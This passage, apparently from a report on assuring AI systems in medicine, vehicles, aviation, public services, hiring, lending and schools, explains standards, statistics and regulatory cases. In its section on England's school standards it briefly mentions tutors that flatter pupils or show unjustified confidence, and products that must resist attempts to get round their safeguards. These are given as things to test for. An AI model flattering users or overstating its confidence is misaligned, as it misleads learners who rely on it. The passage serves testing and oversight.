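This record is relevant to how the FDA regulates medical devices that use generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper the agency published on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The paper changes no policy, as the law firm Katten points out, but Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the priorities for fiscal 2027. Relying more on monitoring would make sense only if it found faults quickly. Of the recalls that Lee and colleagues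 counted, 59 per cent were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years.

### Utah's staged release

A developer can also limit the harm from uncertain evidence by releasing a system in stages. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

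| Patients | What a physician does | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Common errors, before they cause harm |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Less common errors, though the patient may already have the medicine |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | A large rise in errors, if the sample is big enough |

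Each stage covers a small number of prescriptions. If 1 per cent of prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contained no errors. The chance that all 500 contained none would be less than 1 per cent, so the middle stage makes errors much more likely to show up. The usefulness of the last stage depends on the sample size. With 20 prescriptions a week and an error rate of 2 per cent, two in three weekly samples would contain no errors.

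Loosening supervision this quickly is easier to defend for acne creams than for blood thinners, because most mistakes with acne creams would do limited and reversible harm. Even so, the number of patients alone is a weak reason for moving to the next stage. A pilot like this should also set a maximum error rate for each stage and go back a stage if the system exceeds it. As with the examiners in the essay trial, the physicians should record their own choice for some patients before they see the system's.

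### Four standards for road vehicles

Cars pose a different problem, because nobody can review a decision to brake before it takes effect. Four documents each cover a different part of making that decision safe. The examples below concern a driverless taxi.

| Document | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A short circuit cuts off the camera |
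| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing has broken | The camera works, but the model takes a pale lorry for sky |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of the AI itself | The training data contain too few pale lorries |
| UL 4600 | Whether the whole safety argument holds | The company must show why the taxi is safe enough despite all of the above |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (from 1 to 3), exposure (from 1 to 4) and controllability (from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly ever prevent the harm). These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D the strictest. A common shortcut is to add the ratings, so that a total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

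Removing the driver can raise the sum. Suppose a fault could kill (*S* = 3), in a situation that arises on most journeys (*E* = 4), but nearly any driver could correct it by steering (*C* = 1). The total is 8, or level B. In a driverless taxi, *C* may rise to 3 for the same fault, which makes the total 10, or level D.

A model can misidentify a pedestrian even when no part is faulty, so **ISO 21448**, published in 2022, matters more for AI. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards through varied testing, and can then work on the ones they find. Some hazards will always remain unknown, so the developers have to argue that this group is small enough.

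**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, connects the two older standards to machine learning. It covers the life cycle of the datasets and the argument that the AI meets its safety requirements. It is a publicly available specification, so it has been through less of ISO's approval process than a full standard.

**UL 4600** requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who supervise it. It lists at length the subjects that the case must address, and requires an independent assessor to check the case. It doesn't set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. Its most useful idea for other sectors is to attach measurements to the claims in the safety case. If a company claims that its autonomous taxi detects pedestrians at 60 metres, every detection on the road at a shorter distance counts against the claim, even if nobody gets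 hurt.

All four are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. Two companies can therefore present very different evidence for similar cars.

### Why 275 million miles are not enough

The most obvious evidence would be a long drive without a death. Kalra and Paddock, in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how long it would have to be. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rate *λ* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a fleet has that rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is approximately *e*^(−*λn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

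*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *λ* = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and if two occur, it rises to 578 million.

A good system will often fail this minimum test, as with the smallest sample of essays. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have none only 22 per cent of the time. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent either way, the company would need data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

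The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Any major software update could change the death rate, and then the earlier miles would no longer count fully as evidence. The average for human drivers includes drunk driving, old cars and country roads at night, so a taxi that drives only on city streets in sunny weather should be compared with people driving in the same conditions.

### Simulation and fleet data

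Simulation helps mainly with situations too rare or too dangerous to try on the road. Engineers can make a child run out from behind a van at ten distances, five speeds and four levels of light, which gives 200 versions of an event that a test car might never meet. They can also estimate an overall failure rate by adding up the situations:

failure rate = Σ *fᵢ* × *pᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is how often situation *i* occurs per mile and *pᵢ* is the chance that the car fails in it. If a child runs into the road once every 100,000 miles and the car fails in one in 1,000 simulations of this, the situation adds one failure per 100 million miles.

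If the simulated child is easier to see than a real one, *pᵢ* and the resulting estimate will be too low, so engineers need to repeat some of the runs on a test track with a dummy. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, however dangerous. A billion simulated miles are therefore not a substitute for 275 million real ones, though simulation can reveal faults much sooner.

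Fleets of driverless taxis now provide real data on crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for the taxi company Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. They reported about 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Non-fatal crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. For example, if human drivers had one serious crash every 5 million miles, 15 million driverless miles without any would support the claim that the fleet's rate is no higher.

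The researchers had an obvious interest in the result, but American companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the counts. The benchmark is easier to dispute because people don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

Deaths remain harder to assess. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. At the death rate for human drivers used in the RAND calculation, a fleet would average 1.4 deaths over that distance and have a one-in-four chance of none. Fewer serious injuries plausibly go with fewer deaths, but this is not certain, since a car could avoid many ordinary collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed. The main gap in this sector is evidence about such rare mistakes, above all after an update.

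### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation has an even stricter target. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the same formula as for cars, engineers would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to show statistically that an aircraft meets the target. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

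Aircraft makers therefore rely on a careful software development process. Under the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, they trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised its structure. Neither check works well for a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. Engineers can't trace individual parameters, of which there are millions, to requirements. The network also runs nearly the same calculations for every input, so a few tests may exercise all the code while revealing almost nothing about the model's mistakes.

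The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses an approach called learning assurance. It consists of planned steps that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will work on data it hasn't seen. EASA developed it with the company Daedalean in a 2020 study, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*.

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA's process is a W because the model goes through two rounds of development and verification. For a system that finds the runway in camera images and shows it to the pilot, it could run like this:

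1. **Set the requirements and the operating domain.** The team specifies how precisely the model must locate the runway, and in what light, weather and range of distances.
2. **Manage the data.** It collects and labels images, checks that they cover the whole domain and keeps the test images apart.
3. **Train the model.** It records the design, the settings and the reasons for choosing them.
4. **Verify the trained model.** It measures errors on unseen images and checks that small changes, such as a little haze, don't move the runway much. This completes the first V.
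5. **Convert the model for the aircraft.** The onboard computer may use less precise numbers than the computer that trained the model.
6. **Verify the converted model.** The team repeats tests on the real hardware and then tests the model inside the whole system, which completes the second V.
7. **Check the data and the learning independently.** Someone goes back over whether the data really met their requirements and whether the team followed the process.

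The second V is distinctive because it tests the model after conversion. A model that locates the runway perfectly on a workstation might place it several metres to one side once converted, and a team that tested only the original would miss the error.

Learning assurance doesn't show that a model meets the one-in-a-billion target. Mathematical bounds on how well a model generalises are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Designers can add other protection around the model. Suppose the model puts the runway in the wrong place once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one such error in 1,000. Together they let an error through once in 10 million hours, which is still a hundred times too often for a catastrophic failure. This calculation is also valid only if the two fail independently, and both could fail in fog if the monitor also uses a camera. For now, either the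 model has to do a job where failure would be less serious, or the pilot needs another way to find the runway.

### Where EASA's rules stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 1 it assists them, at Level 2 it works with them in a team, and at Level 3 it acts largely independently. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance for the first two levels. The guidance covers models trained before use, but not those that keep learning in flight.

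In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to areas such as aircraft design and air traffic management in later work. It responds partly to the EU's AI Act, which applies to aircraft, as to cars, mainly through the sector's own laws. The proposal is not binding, so a company should check for a final decision before building its programme around the text. Without final rules, the company has to agree each project's requirements with EASA.

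Aviation has the most thorough process of the three fields, but its main gap is experience. Few aircraft depend on machine learning for anything critical, so it is too early to know whether learning assurance prevents accidents. Medicine, by contrast, has more than a thousand AI devices in use but little evidence of how they affect patients.

### What carries over between the sectors

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338 mentions health care and traffic control as areas where AI needs special attention. Much of what the three sectors do would still be recognisable to an engineer from either of the others:

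| Step | Medicine | Road vehicles | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the possible harm | Classes A to C | Levels A to D | Levels A to E |
| Limit the conditions of use | Intended use and patients | Permitted roads, speeds and weather | Operating domain |
| Test the version people will use | Validation at each hospital | Track and road tests | The second V |
| Control updates | Plan approved in advance | Revised safety case | Fresh verification of whatever the change affects |

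The first three steps transfer well, but the grade labels are not consistent across standards. Level A is the strictest grade for aircraft software but the least strict for medical devices and cars, so a supplier that advertises "Level A" software should say which standard it is using.

Advance approval of updates could help carmakers, who already send new software to cars over the air. Their safety engineers could agree with a regulator on which changes are routine and which tests each change must pass. Advance approval is less useful for aircraft at present, because developers first need accepted ways to verify a single fixed model.

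Medical device errors could be measured as a rate, as road vehicle crashes are. A taxi company knows how many miles its fleet has driven, so it can calculate a crash rate. Recall studies usually have no figure for how many patients each device has assessed, and a device with ten reported errors might be safer than one with two if it has assessed many more patients. Hospitals could supply these patient counts from their records.

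Human review transfers least well between sectors because it depends on how much time the reviewer has. A physician in Utah can think about a prescription before the patient collects it, while a driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car has failed to detect a cyclist. A pilot has more time at cruising altitude than just above the runway. Before adopting human review from another sector, a developer should measure how long a person needs to spot an error and act, and compare that with the time available.

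## Public services, hiring and lending

Systems that make or support decisions about benefits, jobs or loans need some requirements that a braking system doesn't. After a crash, investigators know that something went wrong, but someone who loses a benefit or fails to get a job or a loan may never learn that software was involved, and can't easily tell whether the decision was right. A decision can also be accurate but unlawful, if the organisation had no power to make it that way.

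### Testing notice, reasons, appeal and legal authority

Project teams often leave these subjects to the lawyers until shortly before launch, but a team can test them like any other requirement. Suppose a benefits agency plans a tool that decides whether people still qualify for a payment:

| Requirement | Possible test before release |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | A lawyer from outside the project names the provision that permits each step, then works out 50 real cases by hand for comparison with the tool |
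| Notice | The agency sends trial letters and counts how many people receive them and can explain what they must do, and by when |
| Reasons | Staff change the fact that the letter gives as the reason, and check whether the decision changes |
| Appeal | Staff submit appeals against decisions they know to be wrong, and record how many the agency corrects and how long it takes |

These requirements depend on each other. If the tool makes 200,000 decisions a year and 2 per cent are wrong, 4,000 people get a wrong decision. Suppose the letter reaches 80 per cent of them, half of those understand it, 40 per cent of those appeal, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed. The agency then corrects the decisions of 576 people, or 14.4 per cent of its mistakes. If the letter were clearer and 90 per cent of recipients understood it, this would rise to about 1,037 people, without any change to the tool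 or the appeals process.

### Australia's technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) applies a lifecycle to the AI that Australian government agencies build, buy and use. The standard has 42 statements of what an agency needs to do and 148 criteria for doing it, by Dundas Lawyers' count. *AI system lifecycle*, the agency's overview, groups the work into three stages:

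- **Discover** covers design, data, training and evaluation.
- **Operate** covers integration, deployment and monitoring.
- **Retire** covers decommissioning.

Evaluation is part of the first stage, so an agency should finish it before using the system on anyone's case. *Evaluate*, the introduction to the five statements on this subject, distinguishes informal from formal testing. In formal testing, the agency tests a fixed version of the system and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. An agency that bought its system may first have to install it in its own environment. It should also ask the supplier whether the system keeps learning in use.

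Before release, the agency needs several kinds of evidence. *Statement 26* covers the test strategy, including how much real-world testing the agency did, why it chose the cases it tested and whether the results are statistically significant. Under *Statement 27*, a person must check the test design, and the agency must measure performance against metrics it set beforehand, including ones for fairness and bias. It must also test whether people can control the system and whether its outputs meet the explanation requirements. *Statement 29* requires the agency to verify that the system complies with relevant legislation and to test for known security weaknesses. The last of the five statements concerns intended and unintended consequences.

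Each agency sets its own pass marks under the standard. *Technical standard for government's use of artificial intelligence*, the online introduction, says that an agency must satisfy every "required" criterion to meet the standard and should implement the "recommended" ones. But when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) launched the standard in July 2025, it only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it, so the standard's legal force is weaker than the word "must" suggests. The Australian Government Architecture's *AI technical standard for Australian Government* now also lists an addendum on AI agents.

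### Minimum practices in US federal agencies

The US government has a shorter list with more force behind it. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each such use, an agency must:

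1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor performance and harm
4. train the people who operate the system
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model can query the model and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. Querying the model is safer, because with the other method the supplier tests its own product.

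Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer exempt small, short pilots by certifying them, and waive practices that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the earlier policy also had waivers, but agencies must now disclose them publicly.

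The American list has much less than Australia's standard on how to test AI systems, but more on what happens to people after a decision. Its main omission is that none of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that AI contributed to a decision, so someone may appeal without knowing what to challenge.

Most of the argument is now about which systems are high-impact. The memorandum was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that most uses of AI in federal hiring are not. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the excluded uses include tools that evaluate applicants. OPM reasons that a tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it, because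 the official's review then justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

The objection is a good one, especially for tools that rank people. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 applications. The official has reviewed the decision to shortlist those 50, but the tool alone rejected the other 950. Even for the 50, an agency should measure whether the review is independent, for example by planting wrong recommendations as the examination board did in its trial. If an agency decides that a use on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses isn't high-impact, it must at least explain why in writing and publish a summary. The classification also affects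 openness, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain uses on a form but requires them to report each high-impact use individually.

### What would have caught Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that claimed back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The system used simple automation, with no machine learning, to compare the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, it spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

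Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The system averages the annual total of $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that the agency overpaid the student by $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in total, although the student owes nothing.

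| Lifecycle step | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Checking legal authority | Yes. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law |
| Verification against the specification | No. The system divided correctly, as its specification required |
| Validation on real cases | Yes, if the sample included people with irregular earnings and their payslips |
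| Human review | Often, if officers had kept obtaining payroll records from employers |
| Monitoring for drift | No. The method was wrong from the first day |
| Appeals | Only for individuals, unless someone acted on the pattern |

The validation sample matters because averaging gives the right answer for anyone with a steady wage. A test on 500 such people would have found no errors. The scheme mostly affected people who moved in and out of work, so a representative sample would have included many of them.

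The legal check would have come earliest and cost least, but Robodebt also shows that a check has limited effect if nobody has to act on it. The lawyers advised that the scheme would need a change in the law, and it went ahead without one. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped, and the government didn't concede the point until November 2019, in the Federal Court. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". A lifecycle framework would have helped only if approval had depended on the legal advice, and if repeated losses at the tribunal had forced someone senior to decide whether to continue.

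Many AI frameworks would not have applied to the averaging that produced false debts. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Australia's technical standard would probably exclude averaging too, because it uses the OECD's definition of AI, which concerns systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Canada's assessment avoids this gap because it covers automated decisions generally. Other governments should likewise choose safeguards based on how a decision affects people, because a false debt is just as hard to pay when a simple formula produces it.

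### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. They must also notify candidates and tell them how to request an alternative process, though employers need not offer one unless another law requires it.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

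*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each:

| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and some may send notices only to people who apply. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply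 to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

The published results looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it, so the public may see mostly favourable results.

A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. More seriously, 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If *x* applicants are missing this information, the true selection rate for a group lies between

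*selected* ÷ (*applied* + *x*) and (*selected* + *x*) ÷ (*applied* + *x*)

In the earlier example, suppose the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150 and the impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28 per cent if the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants. They also found audits that used invented applicants with random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

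Even with complete data, an audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, the measure set by the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33. An employer should therefore run its own audit before using a tool, with its own applicants and cut-off.

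The city has done little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the changes the Comptroller recommended, and it can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But a system that depends on complaints will probably still miss most faults, because few rejected applicants can tell that a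 tool treated them unfairly.

### How banks manage model risk

Banks have more practice than employers at checking their own models. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It concerned "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. For a model that scores loan applicants, three of its practices work like this:

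- **Model inventory.** The bank lists every model with its owner, purpose, limits and latest validation. If a data supplier reports an error, the bank can find each model that used the data.
- **Independent validation.** People who didn't build the model examine its assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 3 per cent of 1,000 borrowers would default and 45 did, instead of about 30, luck is an unlikely explanation.
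- **Effective challenge.** A second team questions the developers' choices. Its members need the knowledge to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed, which Robodebt's lawyers lacked.

On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists validation, monitoring, governance and outside suppliers among the subjects covered, so the main ideas remain. But the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

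Large banks will probably keep much of the old system anyway, because they lose money when a model approves people who don't repay. They have less reason to check whether it rejects people who would have repaid, since each of those mistakes loses the bank only the profit on one loan, and the bank never finds out. A bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and seeing how many repay.

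Model risk management also protects the bank first. A model can pass validation and still treat applicants unfairly, so other laws have to protect them. In the EU, a bank that scores people for credit will have to complete the fundamental rights impact assessment. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and the second team should test those reasons along with the predictions. If a letter gives a short credit history as a reason, but a longer one would not have changed the result, the applicant may spend years fixing the wrong problem.

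The new guidance excludes simple rule-based software. It also excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use AI. A bank that uses a language model to summarise applications for its loan officers should still add the model to the inventory and have the second team check whether officers reach the same decisions from the summaries as from the full applications.

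## Schools and universities

Pupils and students often use AI themselves, whereas benefit claimants and loan applicants seldom touch the software that affects them. Many of these users are children. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot about fractions is less likely than an adult to notice a wrong explanation or to doubt a flattering one. An answer that contains nothing offensive or dangerous can also damage learning. A pupil who asks for an essay on *Macbeth* and gets a good one misses the practice that the homework was meant to provide.

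Schools are poorly equipped to find such problems before they buy. An examination board can pay examiners to spend hundreds of hours marking test essays, while a school has to take that time from teaching. Mistakes can also have lasting effects, since a grade one step too low can deny a pupil a place on a medical degree, and the pupil may have to wait a year to try again.

### England's standards, heading by heading

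The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) first appeared on 22 January 2025, as guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. An update on 19 January 2026 added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The updated text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), has thirteen headings. They don't follow the stages of a lifecycle, but each fits one or two stages reasonably well:

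| Heading | Main lifecycle stage | What the supplier should do | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Inception | Name the intended learners and subject, and review the purpose after adding features | All |
| Educational use cases | Inception | Choose from eight categories, such as assessment or digital assistants | All |
| Filtering | Design and development | Build in a filter that works throughout a conversation and copes with images, other languages and misspellings | For learners |
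| Monitoring and reporting | Operation and monitoring | Log prompts and responses, and alert staff to harmful content | For learners |
| Security | Verification and validation | Resist attempts to get round the safeguards, and test new versions before release | All |
| Privacy and data protection | Design and development, then every later stage | Assess the effect on privacy during development and for the whole life of the tool | All |
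| Intellectual property | Design and development | Get permission before training on the work of pupils or teachers | All |
| Design and testing | Verification and validation | Test with a realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them | All |
| Governance | Deployment | Complete a risk assessment and set up a formal complaints process | All |
| Cognitive development | Design and development, then continuous validation | Make learners attempt a problem before they see the solution, and monitor the effect on their development | For learners |
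| Emotional and social development | Design and development, then operation | Avoid imitating a person, and limit how long learners can use the product | For learners |
| Mental health | Operation and monitoring | Detect signs of distress and direct the learner to human help | For learners |
| Manipulation | Verification and validation | Check for flattery, pressure and false confidence | All |

The law firm Stone King, in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, welcomes the new requirement that suppliers build in filtering instead of leaving it to add-ons. It also notes that the laws behind the standards have not substantively changed.

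None of the headings covers retirement, so a school's contract has to set out what happens to pupils' work when the school stops using a product. If a product uses a rented model, some requirements are up to the firm that trained it, but under the standards the supplier that deals with the school is responsible for making sure they are met.

The standards cover marking only lightly. The department lists automated marking as a use case, but not among the examples of learner-facing products to which the longest sections apply. The essay tool should "consistently perform as intended", and its maker needs evidence for its claims, but the standards neither set an acceptable error rate nor require the maker to provide one. If a company described its tool as a rough guide for practice essays, the tool could give many badly wrong marks and the company could still plausibly argue that it complies.

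### Evidence for the four added standards

Under the cognitive development standard, an AI tutor should start with hints and give a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also report how often learners ask it to do their thinking for them. A supplier could test the first rule with testers posing as pupils in a hurry. If they typed "I don't know" or a random number as their first attempt in 200 sessions, and the tutor gave the full solution in 130, the supplier would know that pupils can get round the rule in seconds.

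Counting how often pupils let AI do their thinking is harder. The department gives pasting text into an answer box as one sign, but a pupil with dyslexia might paste in an answer they had dictated in another program. Neither check shows whether pupils learn. To find that out, the supplier needs to compare how pupils with and without the tutor do in a later test that everyone takes unaided. The department also expects suppliers to publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates, and such a trial would fit well there.

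The **emotional and social development** standard is meant to prevent pupils from becoming attached to a product. It discourages human names, avatars and phrases such as "I think", with an exception for short role-play, such as in a French lesson. Learners should also have a time limit they can't bypass. A supplier can search thousands of transcripts for forbidden phrases, and check whether a pupil who reaches the limit on a laptop can continue on a phone. Measuring emotional dependence takes longer because someone has to follow pupils for months. Long sessions alone are weak evidence of dependence, since a pupil may just enjoy the subject.

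For **mental health**, products should look for signs such as mentions of self-harm or a sudden rise in use at night, and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for protecting pupils. Specialists in child mental health could test a product by writing realistic conversations, some with signs of distress, and measuring how many of those it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Too many false alarms would cause the same problem as with the sepsis model. Suppose 1,000 pupils use a tutor in a week and 10 are in distress. A product that detects 9 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other pupils sends about 29 alerts, which one person can follow up. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent, it sends 108. The supplier should also explain what the pupil sees when nobody at the school is available to read the alert, such as in the early hours of a Sunday.

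**Manipulation** is the only one of the four standards that also covers products for teachers. A supplier could give an AI tutor the same weak essay twice, once with a note that the pupil's family loved it, and check whether the feedback becomes kinder. The essay tool could break this standard without any conversation, by showing examiners "98 per cent confident" beside marks that are right only 85 per cent of the time. The department warns against such "unjustified confidence", and the tool's maker can detect it by checking calibration.

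These standards are in tension with the requirements under the privacy heading, because a product that monitors for loneliness has to process what a child writes about being lonely. The department's answer is to store as little data as possible, restrict who can see it and report the nature of an exchange without its content. That is sensible, but a safeguarding lead who can't read the message may be unable to tell a real disclosure from a line in a short story.

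### Who checks compliance

At present, suppliers mostly check their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard nine days after the update. Two of its executives had worked with the department on the standards, so the company probably understands them well, but it was also assessing itself against standards it had helped to write. Oak National Academy, which provides lesson materials, assessed its own tools in a similar way, as Urquhart describes in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*.

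The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that such self-reporting doesn't test whether a product is safe in real conditions, while schools are responsible for using it. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, credits discussions with students for many of the additions and suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them, though nobody has published a count.

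The government proposed an outside check on 10 November 2026. According to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, the department would run a certification scheme covering both AI and ordinary school software, and might make it compulsory if too few suppliers join. This would remove the supplier's conflict of interest, but the scheme's value would depend on whether assessors test products or only read documents. Assessors will also need to agree on what the standards mean. AIEOU, a group at Oxford, asks in its *Call for Submissions* for examples of products that meet the standards, fail them or fall in between.

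Policy is changing quickly, so schools should check it before signing a long contract. A week after the consultation opened, the education minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the department's own standards, which list tutoring chatbots as a use case.

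### High-risk uses in the EU and guidance in the United States

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who is admitted to a school, university or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what someone studies next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can reach
- monitoring students for forbidden behaviour during tests

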